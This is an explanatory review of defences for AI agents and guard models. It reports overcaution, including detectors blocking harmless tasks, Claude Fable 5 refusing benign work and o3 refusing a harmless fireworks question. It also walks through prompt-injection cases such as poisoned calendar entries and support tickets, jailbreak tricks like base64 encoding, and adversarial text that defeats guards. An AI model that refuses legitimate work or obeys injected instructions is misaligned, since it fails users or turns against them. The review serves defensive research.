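A calendar entry is part of d, so it can't add an action such as deleting files. The assistant doesn't have to decide whether an instruction in the entry to delete files is legitimate. But d still affects the body of the email, so a malicious entry could alter it. John Doe might receive a false schedule, or a request to approve a payment, from his employee's real account.

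The amount of protection depends on how much each planned action can do. Sending an email to one fixed address is fairly narrow, while a command that moves files is much broader because it may work on any file the user can open.

The assistant also can no longer do tasks whose later steps depend on what it finds in earlier ones. It can't plan "read my boss's email and do what he asks" before it has read the email.

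### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

The dual-model design, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, gives reading and acting to different models. For example, a user might ask an agent to send a receipt to the email address in a customer's letter:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request. It can use tools but never reads untrusted text.
2. It asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to find the address in the letter.
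3. Software stores the answer under a label, and the privileged model sees only the label.
4. The privileged model tells the email tool to send the receipt to that label. The software replaces the label with the real address when it sends the email.

The quarantined model may well try to follow a command in the letter, but it has no tools to carry it out, so neither model has to distinguish commands from information.

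The drawback is that the privileged model can't react to the letter's contents. If the customer writes that they no longer want a receipt, the agent sends it anyway. The designers can let the quarantined model return one of a few fixed answers, such as "send" or "don't send", but they have to think of those answers in advance. The quarantined model may also return a wrong address, and then the receipt goes to a stranger.

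Plan-then-execute and the dual-model design protect users from malicious instructions in text the agent reads. They do much less to stop a malicious user, because both designs treat the user's own instructions as trusted. For example, an agent built either way would still produce a plan for an employee who wanted to steal company data.

### A furniture shop and a software project

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their patterns to ten imagined applications. One is a furniture retailer's customer-service chatbot, which answers questions about sofas and opening hours, files returns and cancels orders. It mainly reads the company's own records, where hidden instructions are unlikely, and its software can block access to other customers' orders. The main risk is that the customer's own message could get the chatbot to say something embarrassing about the company.

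An action selector suits this chatbot well. Software compares each message with a list of approved requests and acts only if it finds a close match, so it refuses legitimate requests that nobody thought to list. If a model has to tidy up the result, the software first removes the customer's message from the model's input so that the message can't influence the wording.

Another application is a software-engineering agent that reads online documentation, installs packages, and writes and publishes code. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, and its actions are powerful. The paper considers three protections:

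- The agent can ask the programmer to approve each sensitive action. This is tedious, and the programmer may overlook something harmful in a long piece of code.
- The agent can use only trusted sources, which makes it much less useful.
- A quarantined model can turn documentation into a bare list of functions in a strict format, with names of at most 30 characters, for example. The agent then has to work without explanations or examples.

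The last option is the safest of the three, but the paper claims only that hidden instructions are unlikely to survive the conversion. By contrast, an action selector that never passes data to the model is immune to instructions in that data. The broader task therefore takes more to protect and still gets a weaker assurance. Limiting the agent's actions also does little about the port script, since writing and running code is the agent's job.

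### What the restrictions cost

The case studies are design exercises without measurements, but Debenedetti and colleagues measured the drawbacks of restricting an agent with CaMeL (2025), which extends the dual-model design. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, and an interpreter runs it and calls the tools. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter also tags each value with its source and who may read it. For example, a security policy can use these tags to stop a private document from going to an outsider, even if the plan includes sending an email.

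The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with prompt injections planted in the material the agent reads. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that an agent defended by CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

This loss is modest, but Li and colleagues found that only 6 of the 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan partway through. Their own test, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require such changes. They also tested Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use and updates the limits as the agent works. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it. The AgentDyn figures are for GPT-4o.

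| Defence | AgentDojo, without | AgentDojo, with | AgentDyn, without | AgentDyn, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 84% | 77% | 53% | 0% |
| Progent | 79% | 76% | 53% | 7% |

CaMeL's score of zero was almost guaranteed, because Li and colleagues chose tasks that defeat a fixed plan, so it doesn't mean that CaMeL would fail at everything people ask of an agent. Progent's drop is more informative because Progent can adjust its limits. Li and colleagues found that it struggled to set accurate limits for a large number of tools, and that its errors accumulated until it blocked almost every useful one. Three commercial models completed 30% to 37% of the tasks with DRIFT, which plans first but can approve some departures from the plan, and 52% to 60% without a defence.

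Those models are fairly old, and a better planner might account for more of what can happen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with newer models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark. A coordinating agent delegated work to four specialised agents, and each agent ran CaMeL separately.

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Loss in points |
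|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 5.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 21.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 43.8 |

The five models lost an average of 21.6 points, and the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost an average of 13.4. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that the loss tends to shrink as models improve. The trend is uneven, though, since Fable 5 lost about as much as the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data.

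Planning ahead is harder still for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because it's impossible to know in advance which windows and buttons will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) has the planner write a program with many branches for different possible screens. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, this design kept 28% of the undefended agent's performance when each task got one attempt, and 57% when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. It also used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

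Neither of these experiments switched on policies for the data itself, the part of CaMeL that could stop an email from going to the wrong person. Such policies can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes. With them, CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks in tests from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), while that paper's own agent completed roughly twice as many with its rules always on. In *SPA* (2026), similar rules cut task completion from 53% to 29% and successful attacks from 0.4% to zero. That is a small gain for such a large loss, though benchmark attacks may be weaker than real ones.

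A stricter policy can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a policy that forbids consequential actions once the agent's working text includes untrusted material, and also restricts who may receive confidential data. An agent under such a policy may be unable to reply to a stranger's email after reading it. The tested agent completed 33.2% of AgentDojo's tasks under this policy, compared with 62.5% under a policy based on where data came from and 83.7% with only the benchmark's built-in defence.

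Designers can also limit agents by type of action, such as reading or writing. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that this lowered task completion by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 in a less strict, interactive version. In 14 of the cases it classifies (78%), the attack and the user's task involved the same type of action. For example, if a user wants to change a scheduled payment and a hidden instruction also changes one, a rule that permits such changes permits both. The agent then needs a more specific limit, such as a list of approved payees, or it has to judge intent.

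### Whether better models can close the gap

Some newer systems restrict agents with much less loss of performance. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes one that performed about as well as an undefended agent on AgentDojo, although its structure caused about 4% of tasks to fail. The system lets the agent continue planning as it works and asks the user before disclosing data. The test assumed that the user approves every disclosure, so it doesn't show how well real users would make those decisions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions.

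*Environment Steering* (2026) reports that rules on the flow of data raised average task success on AgentDojo by 12.7% while reducing successful attacks by 23.7%. The rules were too restrictive for one model, Kimi K2.5, which was already near-perfect without them. By contrast, *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that rearranging a system of several agents can recover only part of the usefulness lost to such rules.

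A developer could instead leave the agent unrestricted and train the model to resist hidden instructions, known as prompt injection. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 improved more on prompt injection than on its other agent safety tests.

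The browser result comes from the developer's own tests. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

Results from different companies are hard to compare. VentureBeat contrasts a 31.5% success rate for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, measured in 129 browser environments before safeguards, with OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, which covers known attacks on a single type of system. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in a version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues made for groups of agents, even without CaMeL. They caution that this may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since attacks in a large public competition succeeded against every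 frontier model tested.

Separate safeguards can also help. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% by adding improved safeguards. *CausalArmor* (2026) describes a guardrail that cleans up untrusted text only when that text, rather than the user's request, seems to be driving the agent's next action. The guardrail is reportedly as secure as strict designs, while the agent remains as useful as an undefended one.

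Simpler detectors did badly on AgentDyn, where the material also contains helpful instructions. One, ProtectAI, cut task completion to below 2% with every model in the main comparison, even without an attack. This is the same false-positive problem, but with third-party text. Models with built-in resistance can also be overcautious. Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, perhaps because the setting resembled a test of attacks.

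For broad agents, training may still be more practical than restricting actions. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents that work through a computer's command line and found that the only added defence that measurably improved security was one built into the model. Versions of CaMeL and Progent adapted to the command line did not, and Progent also made most of the agents far less useful. These adaptations were simplified, so the finding may not apply to the full systems.

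A model's resistance also depends on the setting it works in. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment all failed, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A deployer can therefore benefit from a narrow setting even if the model is well trained. With the IT tool, a better model is less likely to obey a malicious support ticket, and if it does, the address check still stops it from scanning another company's network.

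## One broad guard model or several specialised ones

The company's internal IT tool can check a requested address range against a list, but most questions about harm have no such list, and deployers often leave them to a guard model. They can use one model that covers every kind of harm or several that each cover some kinds. Studies of which works better seem to contradict one another, partly because they use "specialised" in three different senses.

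Some guards, such as Llama Guard, specialise in moderation, meaning that their developers trained them only to classify requests or answers. Llama Guard covers many kinds of harm, so it is specialised only by comparison with a general-purpose model such as GPT-4. Other guards target one type of threat. Meta's Prompt Guard detects jailbreaks and prompt injection, so it isn't designed to flag a plainly worded question about bombs. A guard may also serve a single deployment, as Fence does at JPMorgan Chase.

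These guards would treat the port script differently. Llama Guard would have to classify such scripts as harmful or harmless in general. Prompt Guard should let the request through, because it contains no attempt to trick the model. A guard trained for the airline would block it, and one trained for the IT tool would allow it.

### A general model and a plain question

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compares guards on the market with general models, using a benchmark called BELLS. BELLS sorts prompts by harmfulness (benign, borderline or harmful) and by adversariality (whether they ask directly or through a jailbreak). This can distinguish a guard that recognises harm from one that recognises only jailbreaks, because a jailbreak template can also contain a harmless request, such as one for a hot chocolate recipe.

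The benchmark has 990 direct prompts, including about 30 harmful ones in each of 11 categories, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. Some jailbreaks disguise the text, for example by converting it to base64, a code that looks like random letters and digits. Others wrap the request in a story or come from a language model that rewrites a prompt until it works.

Six general models received little more than an instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. The score combines three rates:

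score = 0.25 × direct harmful prompts caught + 0.25 × harmful jailbreaks caught + 0.5 × (1 − false-positive rate)

The table shows the best and worst general models, followed by the five commercial or open-source guards. The paper's headings for the two detection rates appear to be swapped, since its separate figures for direct prompts mostly average to the rates headed "adversarial". The table labels the rates to match those separate figures.

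| System | Direct harmful prompts caught | Jailbreaks caught | False positives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

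GPT-4 is clearly ahead, but Mistral Large's lead over NeMo and Lakera Guard is well within the margin of error. NeMo also complicates the comparison because it is GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt. The formula inflates the scores of guards that do little. A guard that never flagged anything would score 0.5, and LLM Guard scored 0.700 despite missing almost every direct harmful prompt.

LLM Guard and Prompt Guard did badly partly because they are jailbreak detectors, and Mariaccia and colleagues also tested them on direct questions. The team defends this choice in a companion post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, arguing that a real filter has to handle a wide range of threats. The test is fair for a deployer who installs only one guard, but it is weak evidence of how a jailbreak detector would perform alongside a content filter. The detectors also had trouble with jailbreaks. LLM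 Guard did well against several sophisticated ones but caught none of the prompts encoded in base64.

Llama Guard 4 is a better match for the direct prompts, since Meta built it for content moderation. Its results average about 63%, well below GPT-4's. It beat all six general models in one category, expert advice, where it caught 14 of 30 prompts, GPT-4 caught 9 and DeepSeek V3 caught 1. Unlike a question about a bomb, which is harmful almost anywhere, the danger of a question about medicine or law depends more on who is giving the advice and under what rules. The general models may simply have used a different standard for which advice is harmful.

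A separate guard can be useful even if it runs the same model as the assistant. Mariaccia and colleagues found that general models often answered prompts that they classified as harmful when asked to judge them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour disagreed with its classification on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than 50%, though these figures also count refusals of prompts that the model classified as harmless. In a preliminary test on 100 prompts, a vote among three general models raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%.

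### Newer guards and other threats

Mariaccia and colleagues ran their comparison in January and February 2025. Its successor, described by Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) in *BELLS-O*, covers 33 systems from 17 developers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also measures speed and cost, and the results no longer favour general models everywhere:

- On content moderation, the best dedicated guards and the best general models both caught 93% to 96% of harmful material, with similarly low false-positive rates. The typical dedicated guard was about five times faster.
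- On jailbreaks, general models had the higher median detection rate on three of four datasets and a lower median false-positive rate. The closed frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much.
- On prompt injection, two dedicated detectors did best.

The data may explain part of the change. Waibl and colleagues left borderline requests out of the moderation test, so a guard only had to separate plainly harmful prompts from plainly harmless ones. The bare request for a port script would probably have fit neither group. The tie is therefore good evidence about obvious requests but weak evidence about dual-use ones.

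Their prompt-injection result also fits the nature of the task. To find an injection, a guard has to detect commands addressed to the assistant in a document, whatever they are about, so knowledge of chemistry or finance doesn't help much. Subject knowledge matters more for a disguised weapon request, because the guard has to identify what is being requested.

### Five experts and a router

A single guard that learns to detect many threats may become worse at detecting each one if they require different skills. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) call this task interference in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. In their example, an agent deletes a user's emails without permission. This breaks a rule about what agents may do, but nothing in the conversation would be recognised by a filter for hateful or violent content.

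GuardZoo, a collection built to measure the problem, combines 32,460 conversations and agent records from nine existing datasets and covers 15 categories of harm. Three language models relabelled every example, and people decided the 38% on which the models disagreed. About 35% of the unsafe examples belong to more than one category.

Their alternative to a single guard, RouteGuard, has five small expert models, for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. It works as follows:

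1. A router model reads the conversation and lists the experts that should see it. The list can be empty, in which case the system labels the conversation safe.
2. Each expert on the list looks only for the categories in its own field and returns the ones it finds, or "none".
3. The system combines the experts' answers and labels the conversation unsafe if any expert found a violation.

An expert can't catch requests that the router doesn't send it. If the router sends 95% of cyberattack requests to the cybersecurity expert, and the expert detects 95% of those, that route catches only about 90% of all cyberattack requests.

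Mo and colleagues trained single guards on the same data for comparison. They also held back two of the nine datasets entirely to test each system on unfamiliar material. In the table, "unsafe" is the F1 score for telling unsafe conversations from safe ones, and "category" is the average F1 score for naming the kind of harm.

| System | Familiar: unsafe | Familiar: category | Unfamiliar: unsafe | Unfamiliar: category |
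|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard, 8B router | 0.915 | 0.710 | 0.663 | 0.304 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.913 | 0.705 | 0.369 | 0.192 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.905 | 0.688 | 0.661 | 0.289 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.909 | 0.697 | 0.656 | 0.245 |

RouteGuard has only a tiny advantage on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, it is far better than Qwen3Guard, the model its router and experts are built from, but only slightly better than Llama Guard 3 at separating safe from unsafe. Choosing a different base model therefore achieved almost as much as splitting the work among experts. Every system also lost more than half of its category score on unfamiliar data, a much larger drop than the differences between designs.

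The evidence for interference is stronger in some fields than in others. The smallest agent-safety expert scored 0.94 in its field, against 0.81 for a single guard of the same size, and the cybersecurity and physical-harm experts also outscored the single guard. For non-violent misconduct, the small single guard scored slightly higher than the expert. Among the largest models, the single guard scored higher on social risks. Agent safety probably gains most from a specialised model because its rules concern actions and have little in common with rules about speech.

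Mo and colleagues tested whether having five models helps even if none of them specialises. They trained five experts on all categories and gave them a router too. The best version of this arrangement was slightly better than RouteGuard at naming categories when the router was small, but RouteGuard did better when the router was larger.

A more practical advantage is that developers can add an expert for a new threat without changing the others. They then update only the router, using a 20% sample of the data from all fields. Single guards trained on one field after another got worse at naming the kinds of harm, but a team able to retrain a single guard on the data from all fields would avoid much of that loss.

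### The same request under different rules

Cybersecurity is a type of threat, while finance and education are settings where people use AI, each with its own rules. A person's home address may be forbidden in a social media post but necessary on a payroll form. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well guards handle such differences, using more than 150 written policies from eight domains. The sources include technology companies' conduct rules, bar associations' guidance and the EU AI Act.

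A language model extracted more than 1,000 specific rules from these documents. Other models with few safety restrictions then wrote requests and conversations that break a given rule. For each unsafe example, the team also generated a safe one on the same subject, so that a guard couldn't succeed just by spotting sensitive words. The finished test has more than 100,000 examples.

The table gives the F1 scores of four of the 19 guards. One of them runs on GPT-4o, a general model.

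| Guard | Streaming services | Finance | Law | Code generation | Cybersecurity | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Guard on GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| MDJudge 2 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.05 |

The guard built on GPT-4o did best on social media and streaming but fell behind in fields with formal rules. Granite Guardian, a small dedicated model from IBM, led in finance, law and education. Kang and colleagues suggest that IBM trained it with regulated businesses in mind. A deployer who picks a guard by its average score could therefore get one that does poorly in their own field.

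Some of these scores are worse than they look, because a guard that flagged everything would get an F1 score of about 0.67. The test pairs safe and unsafe examples, so that guard would catch every violation and be right half the time. No guard scored that high in code generation. The same comparison weakens the paper's claim that smaller guards can beat larger ones. Llama Guard 3 1B scored higher on average than the 8B version, but its figures imply that only about half of the examples it flagged were unsafe, which is no better than guessing.

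Newer versions of a guard don't necessarily improve on every kind of harm either. On rules taken from Instagram, the Llama Guard series' average score rose from 0.29 in the first version to 0.61 in the fourth, with large gains on misinformation. But its hate speech score fell slightly between the third and fourth versions, from 0.78 to 0.73, which would be consistent with interference.

Strong performance in a domain also gave little protection against deliberate evasion. Kang and colleagues took unsafe examples that the five strongest guards had all caught and added text designed to mislead a guard. Granite Guardian 5B then missed 93% of them, while WildGuard, which had not led in any domain, missed only 20%.

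### Guards that recognise the dataset

A guard can also score well on a test because the test resembles its training data. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A probe trained on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones correctly classified more than 98% of further prompts from the same sets. On harmful prompts from two other collections, the probes caught at most 43%, and sometimes none.

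The researchers then removed the harm from the prompts but kept their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, the probes classified most of them as harmless, so they had apparently learned the phrasing of the harmful datasets. They also flagged 40% to 80% of safe questions such as how to kill (stop) a Python process, which suggests they had learned vocabulary as well. A simple statistical method that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

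These probes learned from only two datasets at a time, which makes such shortcuts easy to learn. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the AI security company Zenity, used 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary office emails. He trained a probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

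His measure is AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random malicious example a higher score than a random harmless one. For a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 when the training and test examples came from the same datasets and 0.912 when they didn't. The gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 points across four models. Seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its training sources failed to close it.

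An AUC of 0.912 is still far better than chance, so variety in the training data seems to help a great deal. But results varied widely around that average. The probe on Llama caught 99% of one set of attacks on agents, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none. At the default threshold, the Llama probe wrongly flagged about 17% of the ordinary office emails but only 0.4% of a set of general questions. The second figure would be of little use to a company that wants to guard an email assistant.

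Fomin also compared his probe, at a stricter threshold, with other guards. The table shows what share of each kind of attack they caught. The third guard is Llama 3.1 8B itself, instructed to classify the prompt.

| | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama 3.1 as judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 37% | 97% | 86% | 65% |
| Jailbreaks | 49% | 29% | 60% | 60% |
| Injections in emails, code and tables | 37% | 27% | 7% | 53% |
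| Attempts to extract secrets | 100% | 15% | 32% | 69% |
| False positives on harmless prompts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

Each of the three ready-made guards has strengths and weaknesses. Llama Guard does best on harmful requests in conversation, which it was trained to detect. The probe is by far the best at detecting injections, and it caught more than half of the attacks of every kind. However, it needs access to a model's internal activity, so a deployer who uses a closed model through an API would need to run a second, open model alongside it.

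In *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), David and Fomin improved such probes with little extra computation. After the user's message, they added a short instruction to classify it, then read the model's internal activity at the end of the instruction. This raised the AUC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about 4 points. Asking the model to sort messages into "A" and "B" helped about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The real labels were useful mainly when the probe had to keep false positives at 1%.

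Detecting out-of-scope requests seems easier for probes than detecting harmful ones. The scope probes that Yunis and colleagues tested worked well on unfamiliar kinds of irrelevant request. Those requests differed from the permitted tasks in subject, whereas a harmful request and a harmless one may share a subject and almost all their wording.

### Training a guard to name the purpose

If guards rely too much on wording, their developers could train them to infer the user's aim. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe the user's aim in each of 1,275 prompts in one sentence, then label the prompt safe or harmful. They chose prompts on which an earlier classifier was unsure, many of which had a misleading cover story.

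They used these descriptions in several kinds of training. In the most successful one, Llama 3.1 8B writes some reasoning, a statement of the user's intent and a label, and training favours the outputs that earn the highest reward:

reward = format × label × length × intent

The label term is zero if the label is wrong, so a good description can't make up for a wrong label. The intent term depends on another model, which checks whether the description matches the one a person wrote. On a sample, that model agreed with an expert 74% of the time, while two people agreed 80% of the time.

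| Guard | Average F1 on five public benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the full reward | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without the terms for length and intent | 0.818 |
| GPT-5.4, without further training | 0.815 |
| Nemotron Safety 4B, the best existing dedicated guard | 0.809 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without further training | 0.749 |

A small model with the right training can therefore compete with a much larger general one, consistent with the moderation results in BELLS-O. The difference of 0.018 between the first two rows is the direct evidence that rewarding intent helps. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came without that reward, although both trained versions had to state an intent before giving a label.

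In this experiment, intent means what a reader can infer from the prompt. The people who wrote the descriptions didn't know the senders, and when two of them labelled the same prompt, their agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The training helps a guard detect a cover story that a careful person would also detect. It doesn't help with the bare request for a port script, and some errors on dual-use requests remained after every kind of training.

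Understanding a request and deciding whether to allow it are partly separate skills for a guard model. In several cases, a less thoroughly trained version of the guard correctly described a prompt's harmless aim but still labelled the prompt harmful, apparently because of an alarming word.

### A broad model with the deployment's own policy

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from the difference between understanding a request and knowing which rules apply to it. Broad knowledge helps a guard understand requests, so general models do well on disguised ones, where the guard must decode base64 or follow a long story. It doesn't include what a particular bank, school or airline allows. RouteGuard's experts and Granite Guardian gain most where the rules differ from those of ordinary content moderation.

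A deployer could try to combine the two approaches by giving a broad model a written policy. The model receives the policy with each request, decides which rule applies and returns a verdict. For the IT tool, the policy might allow staff to scan company machines, forbid scanning anyone else's, and require a person to review requests to hide a scan from the security team. A broad model could recognise "see what answers on these machines" as a scan even if the policy never uses those words. If the company changed its rules, it could edit the policy without retraining the model.

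Results so far are mixed. GPT-4o mini did well when it compared the Singapore team's invented prompts with a product's system prompt, but GPT-5.2, given written instructions, missed nearly all the real off-topic queries to JPMorgan Chase's chatbot. The second result tests the idea most closely, though it covers only one product.

OpenAI designed GPT-OSS-Safeguard to apply a policy that the deployer supplies. On Ferrao and colleagues' benchmarks, its 120B version scored 0.807, and the ordinary GPT-OSS model of the same size scored 0.803. These benchmarks test general safety, so the scores don't show how well GPT-OSS-Safeguard would apply a particular deployer's policy, such as an airline's rules.

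The wording of instructions can greatly affect what a model flags. When Fomin tested Llama 3.1 as a judge with four different prompts, the share of hidden injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%. The prompt that produced the 93% rate told the model to act as a security analyst, but with it the model also flagged 91% of one set of harmless emails. A policy that seems clear to its author may have similar side effects.

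A deployer can look for them by borrowing the method behind Poly-Guard. For each rule in the policy, the deployer writes a request that breaks it and a very similar one that doesn't, then runs the guard on both, with and without the policy. The test should also include real requests, because the Singapore and JPMorgan Chase results differed so much. For the IT tool, one pair would differ only in the address range. If the guard confuses the two ranges, a better policy may not help, and the company should leave that rule to the software that already checks the list.

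## Safeguards for products that stay general

A general assistant can't check a port scan against a list of company addresses, because its users work for thousands of different companies or for none. Its developer also can't narrow its scope without losing what people use it for. But the developer can judge something easier to observe than each user's purpose, such as the answer the model is about to give or the user's credentials.

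### Judging the answer instead of the asker

OpenAI used to train its models to decide from the prompt whether to comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two prompts about fireworks. Both ask for the same specifications of a circuit that ignites a small charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered one in full and flatly refused the other, which began "Tell me how to light" and so suggested slightly more strongly that the user planned to do it.

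OpenAI replaced this method in GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. The new method, safe completion, trains the model to give the most helpful answer that a written safety policy allows. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then practises on further prompts and earns a reward for each answer:

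reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer gets a safety score of 1 if it follows the policy, 0 if it severely breaches it, and something in between if the breach is minor. An answer can get a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative.

Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked email account. With invented scores, three possible answers would earn the following rewards:

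| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method that works on anybody's account | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| How the provider's recovery process works | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The model learns to give the third answer, and it doesn't need to know whose account it is.

OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on wrongdoing. The policy used to depend on whether the user wanted advice or instructions for something illicit, but it now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A question about how car thieves work, for example, can now get a broad overview of well-known methods.

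The policy therefore sets in advance how much detail is acceptable for everybody. The model does not have to guess each user's intent, but a licensed pyrotechnician who needs the circuit specifications gets the same general guidance as an arsonist. The model should still refuse information that the policy otherwise allows if a user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training using a pair of models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. Both comparisons used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, and another model graded the answers. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Those two models also differ in many other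 respects, so the matched pair is better evidence about the training. In that pair, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and made little difference overall on the others, although it did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activities.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy then compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which they found each model's answer more helpful than the other's. The remaining comparisons were ties.

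| Model | Safe answers | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair: safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Helpfulness improves much more than safety. This makes sense, since a refusal-trained model already avoided most unsafe answers by giving no answer.

The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The grader judged each answer separately, so the results don't show whether a user could assemble a dangerous method from several harmless overviews.

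### The same task under three purposes

OpenAI's prompts came from different people with different tasks, which makes it hard to tell whether a model was responding to a prompt's purpose or its subject. OpenSafeIntent avoids this problem by including three matched versions of each task. Uppaal and colleagues used it to test 20 models.

Their main measure, Triplet Safety, is the share of tasks on which a model answers all three versions safely. Suppose that, on 100 tasks, one model gives unsafe answers only to the dual-use version of 30 tasks, while another gives unsafe answers to all three versions of 10 tasks. Each gives 30 unsafe answers out of 300, so both average 90% safe answers, but the first model's Triplet Safety is 70% and the second's is 90%. Among the models tested, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar averages, but GPT-5.4 had the higher Triplet Safety.

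Small changes in wording also affected the results. The researchers gave each model five versions of every dual-use prompt, all with the same meaning. On average, a model answered all five safely for about 53% of the tasks, all five unsafely for about 21%, and only some of them safely for about 25%. An attacker who gets a safe but useless reply can therefore reword the question and try again with almost no effort.

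The test also casts doubt on high-level answers as a compromise. Graders judged about 58% of the high-level answers to dual-use prompts unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for direct answers. A high-level answer can leave out the steps and still reveal which weak point to attack. But models may choose high-level answers for the riskiest prompts, so the comparison doesn't prove that leaving out the steps is useless.

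Answers that turned the request into a safer task were unsafe much less often, about 19% of the time. If someone asks how to scan a network without setting off its alarms, a high-level answer might explain why slow scans often go unnoticed, while a reframed answer would explain how to set the alarms to detect slow scans. An administrator can use that to protect a network, but it helps an intruder much less.

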